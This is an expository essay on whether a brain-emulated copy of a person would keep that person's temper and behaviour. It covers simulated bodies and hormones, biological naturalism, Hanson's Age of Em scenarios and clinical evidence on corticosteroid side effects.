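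The hard part is knowing what the chemicals do. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation was "somewhat likely" to need the body's chemistry, and they rated the work of modelling it as medium because it would require data and models that did not yet exist. The brain model also has to be able to respond to the chemicals. Raising the cortisol in a copy's simulated blood will have no effect if its simulated neurons have nothing that corresponds to cortisol receptors. A more realistic body may therefore require a more detailed brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most current brain models still leave out neuromodulators.

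### Adequate and convincing bodies

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two standards for a simulated body. An "adequate" body gives the copy enough information of the right kind to function and act. A "convincing" one feels the same, or almost the same, as the original body. They think early emulations would need only an adequate body, so they don't expect the body to be a major bottleneck. They mention that simple models of nutrients and hormones could be added if someone wants a realistic response to hunger and eating.

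An adequate or convincing body doesn't guarantee that the copy will behave like the original. An adequate body, like the simple virtual one Karnofsky imagines, might never get hungry. A convincing body could feel exactly right to the copy while its cortisol followed a very different pattern from the original's, because people don't consciously feel most of the chemical changes in their blood. To preserve the original person's temper, the body would have to enter the relevant states when hers would have.

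### The person's own body or a generic one

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a copy would need a replica of the original person's body or whether a standard body would be enough.

One argument for giving the copy a replica of the person's body is that the brain and spinal cord tune her movements to the length of her limbs, the distribution of her weight and the properties of her muscles. A paramedic who can put a needle into a vein in a moving ambulance might lose that ability in a body with longer arms. The other argument is that hormones and other chemicals constantly influence the brain, so reproducing someone's usual temperament and drives might require reproducing their particular chemistry.

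People adapt to unfamiliar bodies. Linssen and Lemmens describe operators who see through a robot's camera and soon feel that they are where the robot is. When someone holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin response resembles that of a person in danger. The feeling breaks down if the signals arrive late or if sight and touch disagree. It is also unclear whether a human brain could learn to control the body of a snake or a crow. A new body may also change how a person behaves. In virtual reality experiments that Linssen and Lemmens cite, people inferred from an avatar's appearance how they were expected to behave, and then behaved that way.

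The main reply, which Zanichelli and colleagues credit to a 2022 work by McKenzie, is that the structure and activity of the brain hold lasting memories and personality traits, while the rest of the body mostly produces passing states such as moods and the effects of hormones. If so, a copy could manage with any body that gave it a working connection to the world, as long as its brain could adapt.

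*Embodied Brain*, an essay on brain preservation, makes the same case in more detail. Surgeons can replace hearts, lungs, livers and kidneys without any clear effect on a patient's memories or underlying personality. People whose thyroid gland fails often become depressed or forgetful, but replacing the missing hormone can make them feel like themselves again. The essay concludes that the brain is the only part of the body a revived person could not do without. An essay on OUPblog rejects the premise that the brain "stores" memories and character traits. It argues that a new living body would change how the brain works so much that the resulting person might not be psychologically like the old one.

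The transplants count against the OUPblog essay, at least for one organ at a time. But a copy would lose all its organs at once, and *Embodied Brain* concedes that this has never happened to anyone. It also concedes that much of its evidence comes from people's own reports that they still feel like themselves, and that measured behaviour or other people's observations would be better evidence.

The distinction between traits and states is harder to draw for lasting conditions. *Embodied Brain* discusses people born with mild hyperinsulinism, whose bodies produce too much insulin. They may become irritable if they go too long without food, and their friends may think of this as part of their personality. A copy with a standard pancreas might lose the irritability. *Embodied Brain* guesses that most people would welcome the change and would not feel that they had become someone else. That may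 well be true, but it concerns identity, and their friends would still notice that the copy behaved differently.

Suppose the paramedic's brain makes her curt once her blood sugar falls below a certain level, and her body reaches that level after six hours without food. Her copy has an exact model of her brain, but its generic body takes twelve hours to reach the same level. The copy is as likely as she is to be curt when its blood sugar is low, but much less likely to be curt after missing lunch. McKenzie's reply works for the probability given low blood sugar but fails for the probability given a missed lunch, which is the one the paramedic's colleagues care about.

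*Embodied Brain* suggests that the key question might be whether a condition is easy to reverse, and accepts that the line between states and traits is not sharp. But reversibility is a poor guide to behaviour. If a woman has had an untreated thyroid problem for thirty years, a pill might reverse its effects within months, but her family has known her with those effects for most of her adult life. A copy with a healthy thyroid could be unlike her from its first day. A hormone level that has stayed changed for decades is hard to call a passing state, even if the change originates outside the brain. Experiments on hormones and hunger can test how much such levels alter behaviour.

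A generic body might still be a good starting point if engineers could adjust it to the person. They could measure the paramedic's hormone levels over several months and record how quickly her blood sugar falls when she misses a meal. *Embodied Brain* points out that her brain also contains information about her body, such as how her limbs feel from the inside. But a brain scan would not directly show how her pancreas responds to food, so engineers would have to measure that separately, preferably before she died.

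This view doesn't rule out copying a person. Linssen and Lemmens assume that brain emulation is feasible, and Thompson and Cosmelli allow for a substitute body made of different materials. Someone who thinks hardware doesn't matter can accept the whole embodiment argument and conclude that the body must be copied too. If a computer can calculate what a neuron does, there is no obvious reason it couldn't also calculate how much insulin a pancreas releases.

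## The view that living matter does something a program would miss

People who hold the hardware view assume that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters to behaviour. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt this, because a neuron is a living cell that burns sugar, repairs itself and releases chemicals into its surroundings as well as passing on signals. They suspect that minds depend on these activities in ways a program would miss. This position is usually called biological naturalism.

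The position covers two claims. One is that a copy might behave exactly like the paramedic but would feel nothing. The other is that it would also behave differently. Only the second is relevant to whether the copy would be curt when she would have been, but people often confuse the two because the same facts about cells come up in arguments for both.

### Claims about experience

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of thinking isn't thinking, just as a simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. In his best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes Searle's description of the answers as indistinguishable from a native speaker's, although the person understands none of them. Searle's argument therefore allows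 a program to match human behaviour. He would deny that the paramedic's copy was really irritated, but he gives no reason to doubt that it would snap at people.

A contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. Whether consciousness is more like addition or like rain, which a simulation doesn't actually produce, is open to dispute. Behaviour is more clearly like addition, because a copy connected to a loudspeaker would produce real words that listeners could hear.

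The neuroscientist Anil Seth also makes the claim about experience. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether it feels like anything to be that system. He argues that only living things are likely to be conscious. An unconscious copy with the paramedic's exact temper would not be evidence against this view. But he also draws on other people's arguments that a silicon brain would behave differently.

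One of those people is the philosopher Rosa Cao. As Pelczar explains in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Cao thinks biology performs functions that nothing else can perform. If she is right, a copy made of other materials would work differently, and its behaviour could differ too. Her view is easy to confuse with that of another philosopher, Ned Block, who suggests that consciousness may depend on the way brains keep converting electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Pelczar explains that Block, unlike Cao, thinks biology contributes something to the mind beyond its function.

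### Mandelbaum on what a wiring map leaves out

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, makes both claims. The argument about behaviour concerns a plan to copy a person's connectome and nothing else:

1. A connectome does not include the levels of neuromodulators and hormones.
2. These chemicals change people's moods and behaviour without changing the wiring. Drugs can quickly make someone sleepy, calm or excited, and testosterone levels help to predict aggression.
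3. Traits such as being calm or energetic depend on these chemicals.
4. So a copy of the connectome alone would not have the original's traits.

Mandelbaum imagines a person full of energy whose copy is "a sickly sloth".

A defender of emulation can accept all of this, because it counts only against copying the wiring alone. Sandberg and Bostrom already expected a copy to need neuromodulators. Mandelbaum anticipates this response and calls it subneural functionalism, the view that the functions that matter are those of things smaller than neurons. Copying a person would still be possible in principle, but the scan would have to record far more, and engineers would have to understand far more about what it recorded. Mandelbaum thinks the project would be infeasible if they had to copy the brain at the level of individual molecules. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to be copied soon,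 but it doesn't show that a copy with the right chemistry would behave differently from the original.

Mandelbaum's other argument is that a copy without experience might never do anything of its own accord. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy that felt nothing might want nothing. If so, the paramedic's copy would never answer the call. It might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to cause action.

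The weak step in the argument is the inference that a copy that feels nothing would do nothing. Mandelbaum assumes, for the sake of argument, that every mental event is a physical event. So when the paramedic reaches for a sandwich, the physical events in her brain that move her arm include the ones that make up her hunger. A program that calculated those events correctly would send the same signals to the copy's arm. The copy would therefore eat the sandwich, even if we said it didn't really want it.

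Mandelbaum considers the lack of a body a small obstacle, because supplying senses, limbs and some objects to handle is much easier than copying a brain. But the hormones in Mandelbaum's examples come from the adrenal glands and the sex organs, so a copy would need at least a model of what those organs do.

### Cao on neurons that do many jobs

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, sets consciousness aside and asks whether anything other than living tissue could have the brain's functional organisation. Cao accepts the functionalist idea that a part counts as a replacement if it does the same job. But Cao argues that neurons and the cells around them do many jobs at once. Each job rules out some materials, and living cells may be the only things that can do them all.

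Cao gives the example of a green brain. There is probably no set of green materials that could do everything brain tissue does, so nobody could build a working green brain, even though the brain's normal greyish-pink colour has no function.

Several of the jobs involve chemistry that has little to do with the wiring. Nitric oxide, a small molecule that affects how neurons signal, passes through cell membranes, so it reaches cells that have no synapse with the cell that released it. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, including startle responses. Seth also cites Chintaluri and Vogels's finding that some neurons' spikes protect the cell from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A neuron may therefore fire partly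 because of its own chemical state, and the neurons it connects to will still receive the spike.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds this argument convincing. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), he writes that a strict functional duplicate of a person probably can't be made of silicon unless it replicates the low-level chemistry.

The argument is most open to challenge where it moves from replacement parts to programs. A chip among living neurons would have to detect and release real nitric oxide, but a program simulating the whole brain could store the amount of nitric oxide at each location as a number. *Digital people*, an essay responding to Karnofsky's FAQ, uses this distinction to argue that simulating a whole brain may be possible even if replacing its neurons one by one is not.

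Seth doubts that even the simulated version would be feasible, because there would be too many locations to simulate. Whether there are too many depends on how finely the program has to divide the brain. Dividing a brain of 1.2 litres into cubes 10 micrometres wide, about the size of a small cell body, would produce 1.2 trillion cubes. Updating each cube a thousand times a second, with ten operations per update, would use less than 1% of the computing speed of the supercomputer El Capitan. With cubes 1 micrometre wide, the job would need about seven El Capitans, and probably more, because finer grids usually need shorter time steps. That is a lot of computing for a single chemical, but it isn't obviously impossible.

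Cao is "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, since fewer of the brain's functions will matter. Cao's doubts apply to the whole range of a person's mental life in ordinary circumstances. A copy that could read a heart trace as well as the paramedic would therefore be little evidence against Cao's view, and much weaker evidence than a copy that matched her temper through months of varied shifts.

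### Godfrey-Smith on metabolism and timing

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind, makes the most direct claim about behaviour. Chalmers assumes in his replacement thought experiment that a patient's behaviour would stay the same while a surgeon replaces the patient's neurons. Godfrey-Smith rejects this assumption in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, where he says that the patient "must behave more and more differently" as the surgeon replaces more neurons.

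Godfrey-Smith has two main reasons. The first is that whether two systems do the same thing is a matter of degree. In a 2023 talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, he asks how accurate the timing in a "perfect" duplicate of a brain would have to be. If one process takes a millisecond longer, the duplicate is slightly different, and a device made of other materials will differ in many such details.

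The second reason is that living cells change through use. A neuron that receives the same stimulus repeatedly responds differently each time, and the brain can build on these changes when it learns. Engineers design computers so that running a program changes the hardware as little as possible. Godfrey-Smith thinks a computer's processing is real but different from a brain's, whereas Searle concludes that a computer only appears to process information.

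Chalmers answers that because brains are noisy, a duplicate only has to produce a response that the brain might have produced. This is close to the standard of staying within the paramedic's own range of behavior. Godfrey-Smith objects that Chalmers compares one operation at a time, while the effects of use build up.

He is right that a single comparison isn't enough. Suppose a copy's synapses become 0.1% too strong each day. Nobody would notice after a day, but if the error compounded uncorrected, the synapses would be 44% too strong after a year. Real brains have mechanisms that keep neurons' activity within limits, and a model that included them might limit the error.

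But a program can also change with use. In Sandberg and Bostrom's equations, the strength of a synapse is part of the brain's state x(t), so it can change at every step while the update rule f stays the same. The copy needs accurate rules for how its neurons change, and with them it should drift as the paramedic would have.

Godfrey-Smith needs only differences in behaviour of a few milliseconds to undermine an argument about consciousness. In his 2023 talk, he leaves open the possibility that an ordinary computer could reproduce everything that matters much. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he suggests that having a nervous system makes a big difference to feeling but perhaps only a "rather fine-grained" one to cognition. He doesn't predict that the paramedic's copy would lose her temper more or less often than the original.

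### Brain rhythms

Godfrey-Smith's more recent work focuses on the slow electrical rhythms that spread across large parts of the brain. They come from charged particles moving back and forth across cell membranes. Spikes and these rhythms affect each other, but Godfrey-Smith thinks they are partly distinct. A model in which neurons influence each other only through synapses might leave the rhythms out.

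Some of the evidence comes from an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The difference let the researchers tell from a fly's brain activity which object it was attending to. Flies normally prefer the larger object. When the researchers associated the smaller one with activity in a reward circuit, the flies became more likely to attend to it, and a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

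This shows that the rhythm goes along with attention, but not that it affects what the fly does. Many neuroscientists think that brain rhythms are by-products, like the hum of an old computer. Block has asked why flickering electric lights don't have more obvious effects on us if the rhythms are so important. Godfrey-Smith accepts that changing a rhythm directly would be better evidence. He cites work in which people did better on memory tasks when a device on the scalp made one of their slow rhythms more synchronised, which suggests that at least one rhythm can influence behaviour.

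Godfrey-Smith agrees that a program could model these rhythms, but says that a computer running it would not have them, because charged particles would not be flowing across membranes in the same pattern. This difference may matter for consciousness, but to reproduce behaviour the model only has to calculate how the rhythms change the timing of spikes. The program would need the shapes and positions of the cells for that calculation, and the scan would also record those.

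### Adding the missing process to the model

A defender of emulation can reply in every case that any process affecting behaviour can be added to the model. Chalmers takes this position in his book *Reality+*, and *Digital people* recommends simulating the brain at whatever level of detail proves necessary. *Digital people* also quotes Godfrey-Smith's concession that a system built from scratch might model the activities he considers important.

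This reply, like the claim that a faithful copy must behave like the original, is true by definition unless someone lists the processes in advance and predicts that nothing else will be needed.

Each addition also requires someone to discover the process, work out its rules and measure it in the person to be copied. Nitric oxide, for example, would be long gone from preserved tissue, so the scan would have to show which cells contain the enzyme that makes it.

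The counter-reply is that the list may extend down to molecules. In that case the brain would lack the scale separation that emulation relies on. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a great deal of computing. Such simulations typically advance in steps of about two femtoseconds, or two millionths of a billionth of a second, so a full millisecond takes about 500 billion steps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a limiting case in which a computer emulates a brain by applying quantum mechanics to every particle, but he calls it unrealistic, and a copy that required it would never be built.

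There is some reason to expect the list to end sooner. Cells constantly replace the proteins in their synapses, often within days or weeks, yet a person can be short-tempered for decades, so a lasting disposition can't depend on particular molecules staying in place. It may still depend on how many molecules of each kind there are and where they tend to be, which is a great deal to measure. In a passage Cao quotes, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta compares the stable patterns in living things to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape as the air in it changes. Cao doubts that descriptions of the brain in terms of such patterns would apply equally well to other materials.

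Seth raises a different difficulty, which extra detail would not remove. He discusses "mortal computation", the idea that a brain's computations may be inseparable from the tissue that performs them. He says an ordinary computer might simulate these computations, but nobody could guarantee that the result would be exact. The paramedic's copy doesn't need to be exact, though, as long as its responses stay within the range of hers.

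### Evidence that would favour either side

Seth describes one way to investigate whether fine detail matters. Researchers have developed measures of "informational closure", which holds when knowing the details of a system doesn't improve predictions of its larger-scale activity. Let v(t) be the activity of an animal's neurons at step t, and m(t) the state of the molecules inside them. For a given input, the neuron level is closed if

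P(v(t+1) | v(t), m(t)) = P(v(t+1) | v(t))

To test for causal closure, a related measure, researchers would change the molecules while holding the neurons' activity fixed, and see whether later activity changed. Computers have causal closure by design. Seth suspects that brains may have it only partly or not at all.

If closure failed at the level of neurons, researchers could add a few chemical concentrations to v(t) and test again. It would support the hardware view if predictions stopped improving after a manageable number of additions, and the view that living matter is special if they kept improving at each finer level, down to single molecules. Even then, the added details would have to affect behaviour, since a detail could change the timing of many spikes without making the animal act outside its usual range.

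These tests would need living animals, studied over long periods. Cao notes that neurons in a dish grow unusual combinations of receptors, and that neurons in brain slices often produce rhythms that are rare in a whole brain. A short recording could miss the gradual changes that Godfrey-Smith emphasises.

A more direct test would be to interfere with one process in an animal, for example by blocking its nitric oxide, and make the corresponding change in a model of its brain. If the animal became more timid and the model did too, without further adjustment, that would suggest the model had captured how nitric oxide affects behaviour. If the model's behaviour didn't change, the researchers might simply have the wrong equation. The failure would be stronger evidence that a program misses something if they had already measured the process well and corrected the equation several times.

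## The view that the copy would start out the same and then change

If the engineers get everything right, including the simulated body, the paramedic's copy will have all her dispositions on its first morning, but its life will be different from any she has lived. People who hold the fourth view expect the copy's conduct to differ from hers almost at once, and its character to change more slowly.

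Conduct can change while character stays the same. Suppose the paramedic is curt in 2% of her conversations when she is fed and rested, and in 20% when she is hungry and tired. If she is hungry and tired for a quarter of her conversations, her overall rate is

0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%.

A copy with the same dispositions but a body that never gets hungry or tired will be curt only 2% of the time. This would be because her situations had changed, though her colleagues might think she had mellowed.

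Suppose the copy becomes bitter over its first year, until it is curt in 6.5% of its conversations even though it is always fed and rested. Its overall rate now matches hers, but its dispositions have drifted, because she was curt less than a third as often when she was fed and rested.

### Hanson's emulated people

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) gives the fullest account of how copies might live. He calls them "ems" and assumes companies can duplicate them cheaply and run them at almost any speed. Within about a century, billions or even trillions of ems might do most of the world's work, mainly in virtual offices, for wages that barely cover the cost of their hardware.

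Hanson applies ordinary economics, sociology and psychology to this society, which makes sense only if ems stay psychologically human. He assumes they would, because brains are too complicated for engineers to reorganise beyond a limited set of "tweaks". He writes in the book's *Introduction* that almost all ems would be near the range of human variation. But a copy could stay within that range and still become a very different person from the original.

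In *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of Hanson's book, the Bayesian Investor blogger is least sure of the assumptions about how hard human-level intelligence is to understand. Hanson is also cautious, and expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quotes this estimate in *Book Review* (2016).

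Hanson also assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. That assumption now looks unlikely to hold, because AI already does a lot of skilled work and nobody is close to emulating a human. This makes his labour market forecast less plausible, but his ideas about how copied people would react to their situation don't depend on how advanced AI is.

### The first day

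Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* contains two fictional accounts of becoming a copy. In one, Alice falls asleep in a clinic and wakes on a virtual mountainside without her chronic back pain. Two weeks later, she compares the change to moving to another country. In the other, someone orders a temporary copy to help with a report, then wakes in a hotel room, discovers that they are the copy, and protests that they had only wanted to make one.

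That protest doesn't require any change of character, because the original would probably have protested in that hotel room too. When a doctor tells the paramedic's copy that the scan destroyed her brain, the copy should react as she would have to the same news. If she dealt with shocks by keeping busy, it may ask for work.

Next, the copy phones the paramedic's husband. What happens then depends partly on how much of her life the copy has kept. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a lawyer who agrees to be copied while she goes on living. For simplicity, he supposes that the original keeps her spouse, her job and any unique possessions, and the copy starts from scratch. The paramedic's copy has no living original to compete with, but it could also have to start from scratch if the law treats her as dead and her house passes to her heirs. The copy would still be loyal to her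 husband, but he might not want to talk to it.

The copy's legal standing also affects how it changes. Karnofsky's FAQ on Cold Takes describes a hopeful scenario in which copies have full legal rights, some money and a contract that keeps them running until at least 100 years after the original's birth. The server's owner can't significantly change the copies' surroundings without their consent. In a darker scenario, owners can run whatever they like.

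The copy of a paramedic who used to argue with her managers might stop arguing with a company that could switch her off. At first, she would only be applying her usual good sense to a more dangerous position. After several years, she might drift from the original as the caution became a habit that lasted even after the danger had gone.

### Running faster or slower

Hanson thinks ems could run at anywhere from a millionth to a million times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. His typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person. If the paramedic's copy ran that fast, a relative's ten-second answer would seem to take nearly three hours. Even a very patient copy would find that hard to bear, so it would probably spend its time with other fast copies. Hanson expects groups running at different speeds to develop their own cultures, and faster groups to have higher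 status.

Running faster than a person could also make a copy less inclined to save. If savings earn 5% a year, a copy running a thousand times faster would wait a thousand years of its own time for that 5%. Hanson pointed out in a 1994 essay that this makes investing less attractive "for a given set of values", so a copy could save less than the original even if it were just as thrifty.

The copy would also diverge from the original sooner in calendar time. After a weekend apart, the husband would be talking to someone who had lived another five and a half years.

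### Backups and the fear of death

Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time. An em that had an accident would then lose a few minutes of memory. He also expects most ems to be comfortable making "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. He expects them to think of ending a spur as choosing not to remember something. In 1994, he compared it to being too drunk to remember a party.

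Many people would not see it that way. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2016) objects that if ems are just human emulations, they may not want a short life. A commenter replies that Hanson's prediction relies more on cultural adaptation than on unusual rationality. Alexander describes another way this could happen without anyone's attitude to death changing: the few people who already think this way volunteer to make short-lived copies and come to dominate the economy. Hanson could therefore be right about ems in general even if a copy of someone who dreads death refuses to make short-lived copies.

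Backups could more directly change how the paramedic's copy acts. She would not enter a burning building without support, because she might die. If her copy controls a robot and was backed up an hour ago, it risks only the robot and an hour's memory, so it might go in. It is as careful as she was but has less to lose. If it gradually became careless with patients, who have no backups, its dispositions would have changed.

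Hanson also expects ems to have a new fear, "mind theft", because a thief who stole a copy could enslave or torture it.

### Not ageing

Hanson expects an em's mind to age even though its simulated body doesn't have to. He argues that brains, like other complex systems, become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings. He therefore thinks that after a few centuries of their own time, ems could no longer compete with younger ones, though nobody has lived long enough to test this.

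Most of his working ems are older than 50 in their own time. He expects them to be calmer, more agreeable and more honest than younger people. The paramedic might have mellowed with age too, so her copy at 70 should be compared with what she would have been like at 70. The two could still differ if pain, illness or falling hormone levels in an ageing body cause some of the usual changes.

### Pausing, resetting and editing

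A paused copy resumes in exactly the state in which she stopped, but if the pause lasts ten years, she may find that her husband has remarried.

Hanson suggests that people might reset a depressed or lovesick em to a version saved before the trouble began. Alexander explains how an employer could avoid fatigue the same way, by saving a surgeon's copy after a good night's sleep, running it until it gets tired, then deleting it and starting again from the rested version. An ambulance service that did this with the paramedic's copy would never run it into the tenth hour of a shift, so nobody would find out that the copy still had her temper.

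Daily resets would also prevent drift, because the copy would never remember more than a day of its new life. But the paramedic would have learned from another year of work, so a copy that stayed as she was on the day of the scan would become less and less like the person she would have been.

Editing could do more damage. Linssen and Koene point out that software could replace every neuron of one type with a different variant while the emulation was running. Alexander expects employers to use such methods to remove any motive that interferes with work. Side effects limit how people use stimulants today, but an employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of a copy's brain and restore a backup if something went wrong. An employer who controlled the copy's reward centre could make it want only to do its job.

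In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that such heavy editing would not be worthwhile. He says that workers get more done when they take breaks, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form and maintain relationships. This is a reasonable argument about jobs that need judgement, but it applies less to a copy doing narrow, repetitive work, or to one whose owner cares more about obedience than output.

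Another of Karnofsky's reasons for doubt is that engineers might be able to run a brain without knowing how to make it more charming. But they could use trial and error. Hanson's 1994 essay describes how someone could repeatedly try crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, from the same starting point. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks someone would probably do it if it worked. Of the causes of change, editing seems the most likely to destroy the original's character, and it could do so very quickly.

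### Selection by the operator

Hanson expects competition to leave most ems as copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the available jobs. They would be workaholics as driven as Olympic medallists, more conscientious and less neurotic than people today. This could make ems as a group very different from humans even if every copy stayed just like its original.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) asks why operators wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, who work hard and never complain. If they did, Hanson could not predict ems' behavior from that of ordinary people. In a later post, Caplan (2016) predicts that most ems would effectively be slaves with "little human personality".

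In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that workers have always varied in how long they work and how much they submit to. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by analogy with people today. In *The Future of Slavery*, he adds that docility is among the traits that go with neuroticism, and that neurotic people tend to be less productive.

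In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson (2016) reports Caplan's answer that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. Hanson replies that docility would matter that much only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Neither has evidence from ems, and the answer may vary from job to job. If Caplan is right, an operator might never run a copy of a paramedic who argues with her managers.

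Operators could also select among copies of the same person. Suppose one runs 100 copies of the paramedic for a year, keeps the ten with the fewest complaints and replaces the others with duplicates of those ten. Animal breeders use a simple formula to predict the effect of such a choice:

R = h²S

Here S is the difference between the chosen group's average and the overall average, h² is the share of that difference the next generation inherits, and R is the resulting change. If the copies average 20 complaints a year and the chosen ten average 8, S is −12. If a third of the difference comes from lasting changes in the copies and the rest from luck, R is −4, and the next 100 copies will average 16 complaints.

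The copies are all the same on the first day, so heritability (h²) is zero and selection can have no lasting effect until they drift apart. After that, repeated rounds of selection could take the paramedic's copies much further from her than any one of them would have drifted without it.

### Whether character survives a new life

Linssen and Koene expect a person's "personality, needs, desires and goals" to shift after leaving the biological body, and recommend testing a copy before this happens. They give no data. Needs could change on the first day, since a copy that can't starve doesn't need to eat. Goals could change within weeks if, for example, a paramedic's copy can't go back to working on an ambulance. Personality probably changes more slowly.

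The usual reply to predictions of rapid change is that people remain recognisable through major upheavals. Someone who emigrates, goes to prison or becomes disabled may lose a home, a career or the use of their legs, but old friends can usually still recognise them in conversation.

Long-term studies give this reply some support. In *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits from Childhood to Old Age* (2000), Roberts and DelVecchio combined 152 studies that measured the same people more than once. Over about seven years, the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.54 for people of college age, 0.64 at around 30, and 0.74 between 50 and 70. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.74 means that about three-quarters of the people who start above average on a trait are still above average seven years later. Some of the apparent change is measurement error.

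Moving abroad seems to have a modest effect on personality. In *Do We Become a Different Person When Hitting the Road?* (2013), Zimmermann and Neyer followed 527 students who went abroad for a semester or a year and 607 who stayed at home. Those who went became more open and agreeable and less neurotic than those who stayed, largely because of the new international relationships they formed. This suggests that a copy's relationships could greatly affect how it changes.

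These figures are limited evidence about copies. A correlation measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, so it would miss a change that affected every copy equally. Everyone in the studies also had a living body, and nobody could reset or edit them. A copy running a thousand times faster than a person would also get through seven years in about two and a half days.

The figures are most relevant to a copy whose life is fairly ordinary. Suppose the paramedic's copy runs at human speed, has a body that gets hungry and tired, and talks to her husband every evening. It answers emergency calls by phone because it can no longer ride in an ambulance. By the end of the first year, it has new colleagues, worries about its server contract and has stopped planning for old age. Its days are very different from hers, but her husband would probably still recognise her temper in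 it. We would have much less reason to expect this if he had stopped calling and the operator had edited the copy each time it complained.

A backup from the first day would help show how much the copy had changed. Researchers could put the backup and the year-old copy through the same long shift without lunch, many times over. If both were curt equally often, her temper would not have changed over the year. If the year-old copy were curt more often, its temper might have changed, or it might just have learned which hospital never answers the phone. If it were curt less often, it might have guessed that the shift was a test. Hanson expects ems to suspect a test whenever something unusual happens, and to behave especially well as a result.

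## What hormones, hunger and illness do to behaviour

Some medical treatments that change the body's chemistry also affect how patients act. These treatments provide some of the best evidence about how a copy would behave if its body were missing or wrong.

Engineers could leave out a bodily signal, such as a hormone level, hold it at the original's average, or simulate its rises and falls from records of the original's body. The paramedic in the earlier example was hungry and tired during a quarter of her conversations, and curt in 6.5% of all her conversations. A copy with no signals of hunger or fatigue would be curt in only 2%.

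Suppose the engineers instead hold those signals at their average, a quarter of the way from fed and rested to hungry and tired. If her temper worsens in proportion to the signals, the copy will be curt in 6.5% of its conversations. That matches her overall rate, but the copy will be as curt after breakfast as in the tenth hour of a shift. If her temper changes only above some threshold, the average may be below it, in which case the copy will be curt in 2% of its conversations. To match both her overall rate and its timing, the copy needs signals that rise and fall as hers did.

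### High doses of corticosteroids

Corticosteroids are synthetic versions of cortisol and other hormones from the adrenal glands. Doctors prescribe them for asthma, arthritis and many other illnesses, often in doses far above what the body produces. The adrenal glands normally make the equivalent of about 5 milligrams a day of prednisone, a common corticosteroid, but a seriously ill patient may take 60.

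Corticosteroids pass easily through cell membranes and change which genes are active. Sofía-Avendaño-Lopez, Rodríguez-Marín and colleagues (2024) explain in *Molecular, Pathophysiological, and Clinical Aspects of Corticosteroid-Induced Neuropsychiatric Effects* that, in the brain, these drugs activate enzymes that make and break down dopamine and related neuromodulators.

The best-known figures on prednisone dose and psychiatric symptoms come from a 1972 report by the Boston Collaborative Drug Surveillance Program, which covered about 700 hospital patients taking the drug. *A Severe Manic Episode Induced by Corticosteroid Treatment*, a case report, repeats them. Symptoms appeared in 1.3% of patients taking up to 40 milligrams a day, 4.6% of those taking 41 to 80, and 18.4% of those taking more. The symptoms include mania, depression and psychosis, and typically begin on the third or fourth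 day of treatment.

Researchers who give patients questionnaires find more cases, probably because questionnaires pick up milder ones. *Neuropsychiatric Adverse Effects of Synthetic Glucocorticoids*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies, estimated that 22% of patients had depression, 11% had mania and 52% had some change in behaviour. The figure for mania is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 46%. Patients on the drugs scored 0.80 standard deviations higher for depression than people not taking them, a large difference.

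Seriously ill people are more likely to be given corticosteroids, and illness itself can make people depressed. Laurence Fardet and colleagues tried to allow for this in *Suicidal Behavior and Severe Neuropsychiatric Disorders Following Glucocorticoid Therapy in Primary Care* (2012), which used British general practice records to compare people who took the drugs with people who had the same illnesses but did not take them. The study covered 372,696 patients, according to Pulse, a magazine for British doctors. Those taking corticosteroids had 1.83 times the rate of depression, 4.35 times the rate of mania and 6.89 times the rate of suicide or attempted suicide of those who did not.

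But two people with asthma may not be equally ill. Researchers who compared the same people's treated and untreated periods found much smaller increases, about 8% for depressive disorders, 23% for bipolar disorder and 25% for anxiety disorders, and no clear increase in suicidal behaviour. They counted only cases that reached specialist care, so they would have missed many milder changes. High doses do seem able to change some patients' behaviour sharply, but the size of the average effect is uncertain. Sofía-Avendaño-Lopez and colleagues report that stopping the drugs resolves the symptoms in up to 80% of cases, which also suggests that the drugs cause many of them.

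These results mean that a calm person's copy might become manic within a week if its body simulator supplied ten times too much cortisol and its model brain had working cortisol receptors. They don't show what would happen to a copy with no cortisol, because every patient had more than usual.

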